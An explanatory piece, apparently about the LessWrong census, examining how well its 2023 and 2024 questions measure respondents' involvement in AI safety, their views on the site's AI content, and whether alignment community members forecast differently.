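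The boundary of the AI category was also moving, which could have hidden a real change. Screwtape reused the options from earlier years, which separate AI from "practical" computing such as programming and IT. In the 2024 results, Screwtape remarked that AI work starts to become practical computer work at some point, and that this point had probably passed. A programmer who adds a chatbot to a company's website could reasonably choose either option. If more of these people chose practical computing each year, the AI share could stay level while the number of people working with AI grew.

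The category is both too broad and too narrow to measure involvement in AI safety accurately. It includes students, as well as engineers who make AI systems more capable and have no connection with safety. It leaves out people who work on AI safety in other fields, such as a lawyer drafting AI regulation, and has no obvious place for someone who runs a training programme for safety researchers.

The answers about employment don't show how many respondents worked in AI safety either. In 2024, 9.8% of respondents did non-profit work. Many AI safety organisations are non-profits, but so are many charities that have nothing to do with AI, and safety researchers at the large AI companies would have chosen for-profit work. Through the LessWrong community, 34 people, or 12.7% of those who answered that question, had found a job or an employee, but Screwtape did not ask what the jobs were.

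Far more respondents used AI than worked in it. About 59% used large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, at least once a day. Among those who said what they used them for, 63% wrote or debugged code with them. Most of these people must have worked in something other than AI, so frequent use is weak evidence of involvement in AI safety.

### The most important problem in each person's field

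Screwtape came closer to asking what people worked on with two other questions in 2024: "What is the most important problem in your field?" and "Why aren't you working on it?" People already working on it were told to write "I am". Screwtape called these the Hamming questions, after Richard Hamming, an American mathematician known for asking his colleagues the same questions.

Screwtape reported "an unsurprising amount of AI Alignment answers" to the first question but did not count them. About 45% of the replies to the second were "I am", much higher than Screwtape had expected.

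The 45% who wrote "I am" could be working in any field, so the figure doesn't show that a large share of respondents were working on alignment. A doctor who named antibiotic resistance and was working on it would also have written "I am". Suppose 100 people answered both questions, 40 of them named alignment and 45 wrote "I am". The number working on alignment could be anywhere from 0, if all 45 had named something else, to 40, if everyone who named alignment was working on it. Multiplying the two percentages gives 18 people, but that is right only if those who named alignment were exactly as likely as everyone else to be working on their problem.

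The 45% may also be too high for all respondents. Screwtape did not publish the number of replies, and people often skip questions that need a written answer. Those who aren't working on an important problem may be more likely to skip this one, because they have to explain why, while those who are can reply in two words.

Some respondents who said they were working on AI safety may also have contributed very little to it. In a comment on the census, one respondent said they would pay a lot for a higher IQ but worried much less about losing a few points, because they expected progress in alignment to depend heavily on high intelligence. A higher IQ might let them contribute much more, while a lower one would only reduce their contribution from negligible to very negligible. This person might have answered "I am" without considering themselves an AI safety researcher.

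The individual answers would partly answer this question, at least for respondents who agreed to have them published. Counting the people who named alignment and also wrote "I am" would give a minimum number who said they were working on it. The count would miss people who skipped the questions or who worked on alignment but thought another problem in their field mattered more.

### What respondents thought of the AI content on LessWrong

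People can also be involved in AI safety as readers. In 2023 Screwtape asked whether LessWrong becoming "extremely heavy in AI alignment content" over the previous three years had been good for the world. On a scale from 1 (no) to 10 (yes), the 452 answers had a mean of 6.7 and a median of 7.

About 74% of people chose 6 or more, the favourable side of the scale. Only 4% were strongly opposed, choosing 1 or 2, while 21% chose 9 or 10. However, respondents were already well disposed towards LessWrong, and 84% said in the same census that its overall effect on the world had been actively good.

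The question was about benefit to the world, so the answers do not show whether people enjoyed the AI posts. A respondent could have found the posts tedious but answered 10 because they thought the research was important, or read them eagerly but answered 2 because they believed the discussion was helping companies build dangerous AI sooner.

Written answers suggest that readers were divided over AI content. In 2023, it was a common answer when Screwtape asked for the best thing about LessWrong and also when he asked for the worst. In 2024, Screwtape had a language model summarise the replies, and the summary listed "AI overload" among the complaints. The summary gave no numbers, so it is unclear whether this complaint had become more common. The 2024 results do not include the question about benefit to the world.

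The 2023 and 2024 censuses asked more generally how likely people were to recommend LessWrong to a friend or colleague. The mean was 6.1 out of 10 in 2023 and 6.0 in 2024, and the median was 7 in both years. If respondents were growing tired of AI posts, this had not yet made them noticeably less willing to recommend the site. But people who had already left because of the AI posts would probably not have taken the census.

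LessWrong readers can also ignore AI. Screwtape skips most of the AI posts, and supposed that someone else reads only those. One user in the feedback thread *How do you feel about LessWrong these days* remarked on the amount of AI content and described it as being for specialists. A user who wrote about fertility and embryo screening, and rarely discussed alignment, still found the conversations on LessWrong better than anywhere else online.

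### Did people involved in alignment make different forecasts?

The published results do not compare the forecasts of alignment community members with those of other respondents. Screwtape compared the reasoning skills of respondents grouped by, for example, how much of the Sequences they had read and how often they went to meetups. None of these comparisons involved alignment community membership, the date of the singularity or the risk of catastrophe.

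The overall results don't show whether the 23.8% of respondents who were alignment community members were more worried than everyone else. The mean estimate of the risk of a global catastrophe was 38.7%. Both groups might have given that mean, so that people with no tie to alignment were just as worried. But the overall mean would have been almost exactly the same if alignment community members had given a mean of 60% and everyone else a mean of 32%, and then a minority with a special interest in AI would account for much of the apparent worry.

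The public dataset could help to separate these cases, but only if the difference is large. With 62 self-described members and 123 non-members, the standard error of the difference between their mean risk estimates would be about 5 percentage points, so a gap of less than 10 points could easily be due to chance. The two groups' median dates for the singularity would have to differ by roughly a decade to be distinguishable from chance.

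Even a clear difference between members of the AI safety community and other respondents would be hard to interpret. People who already think AI is dangerous have more reason to join a community that tries to make it safe, and people who join hear more arguments that it is dangerous. Either effect would make members more pessimistic, but working on the problem could make some people more hopeful that it can be solved.

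Comparing accuracy would be even harder. Screwtape scored the forecasts of the 2023 respondents, who could not choose AI alignment as a community. They did give their field of work, but if the 80 people with Brier scores were typical, only about 12 of them worked or studied in AI. Perhaps 70 people in the field answered the question about GPT-5, but comparing their answers with everyone else's would test them on only one event.
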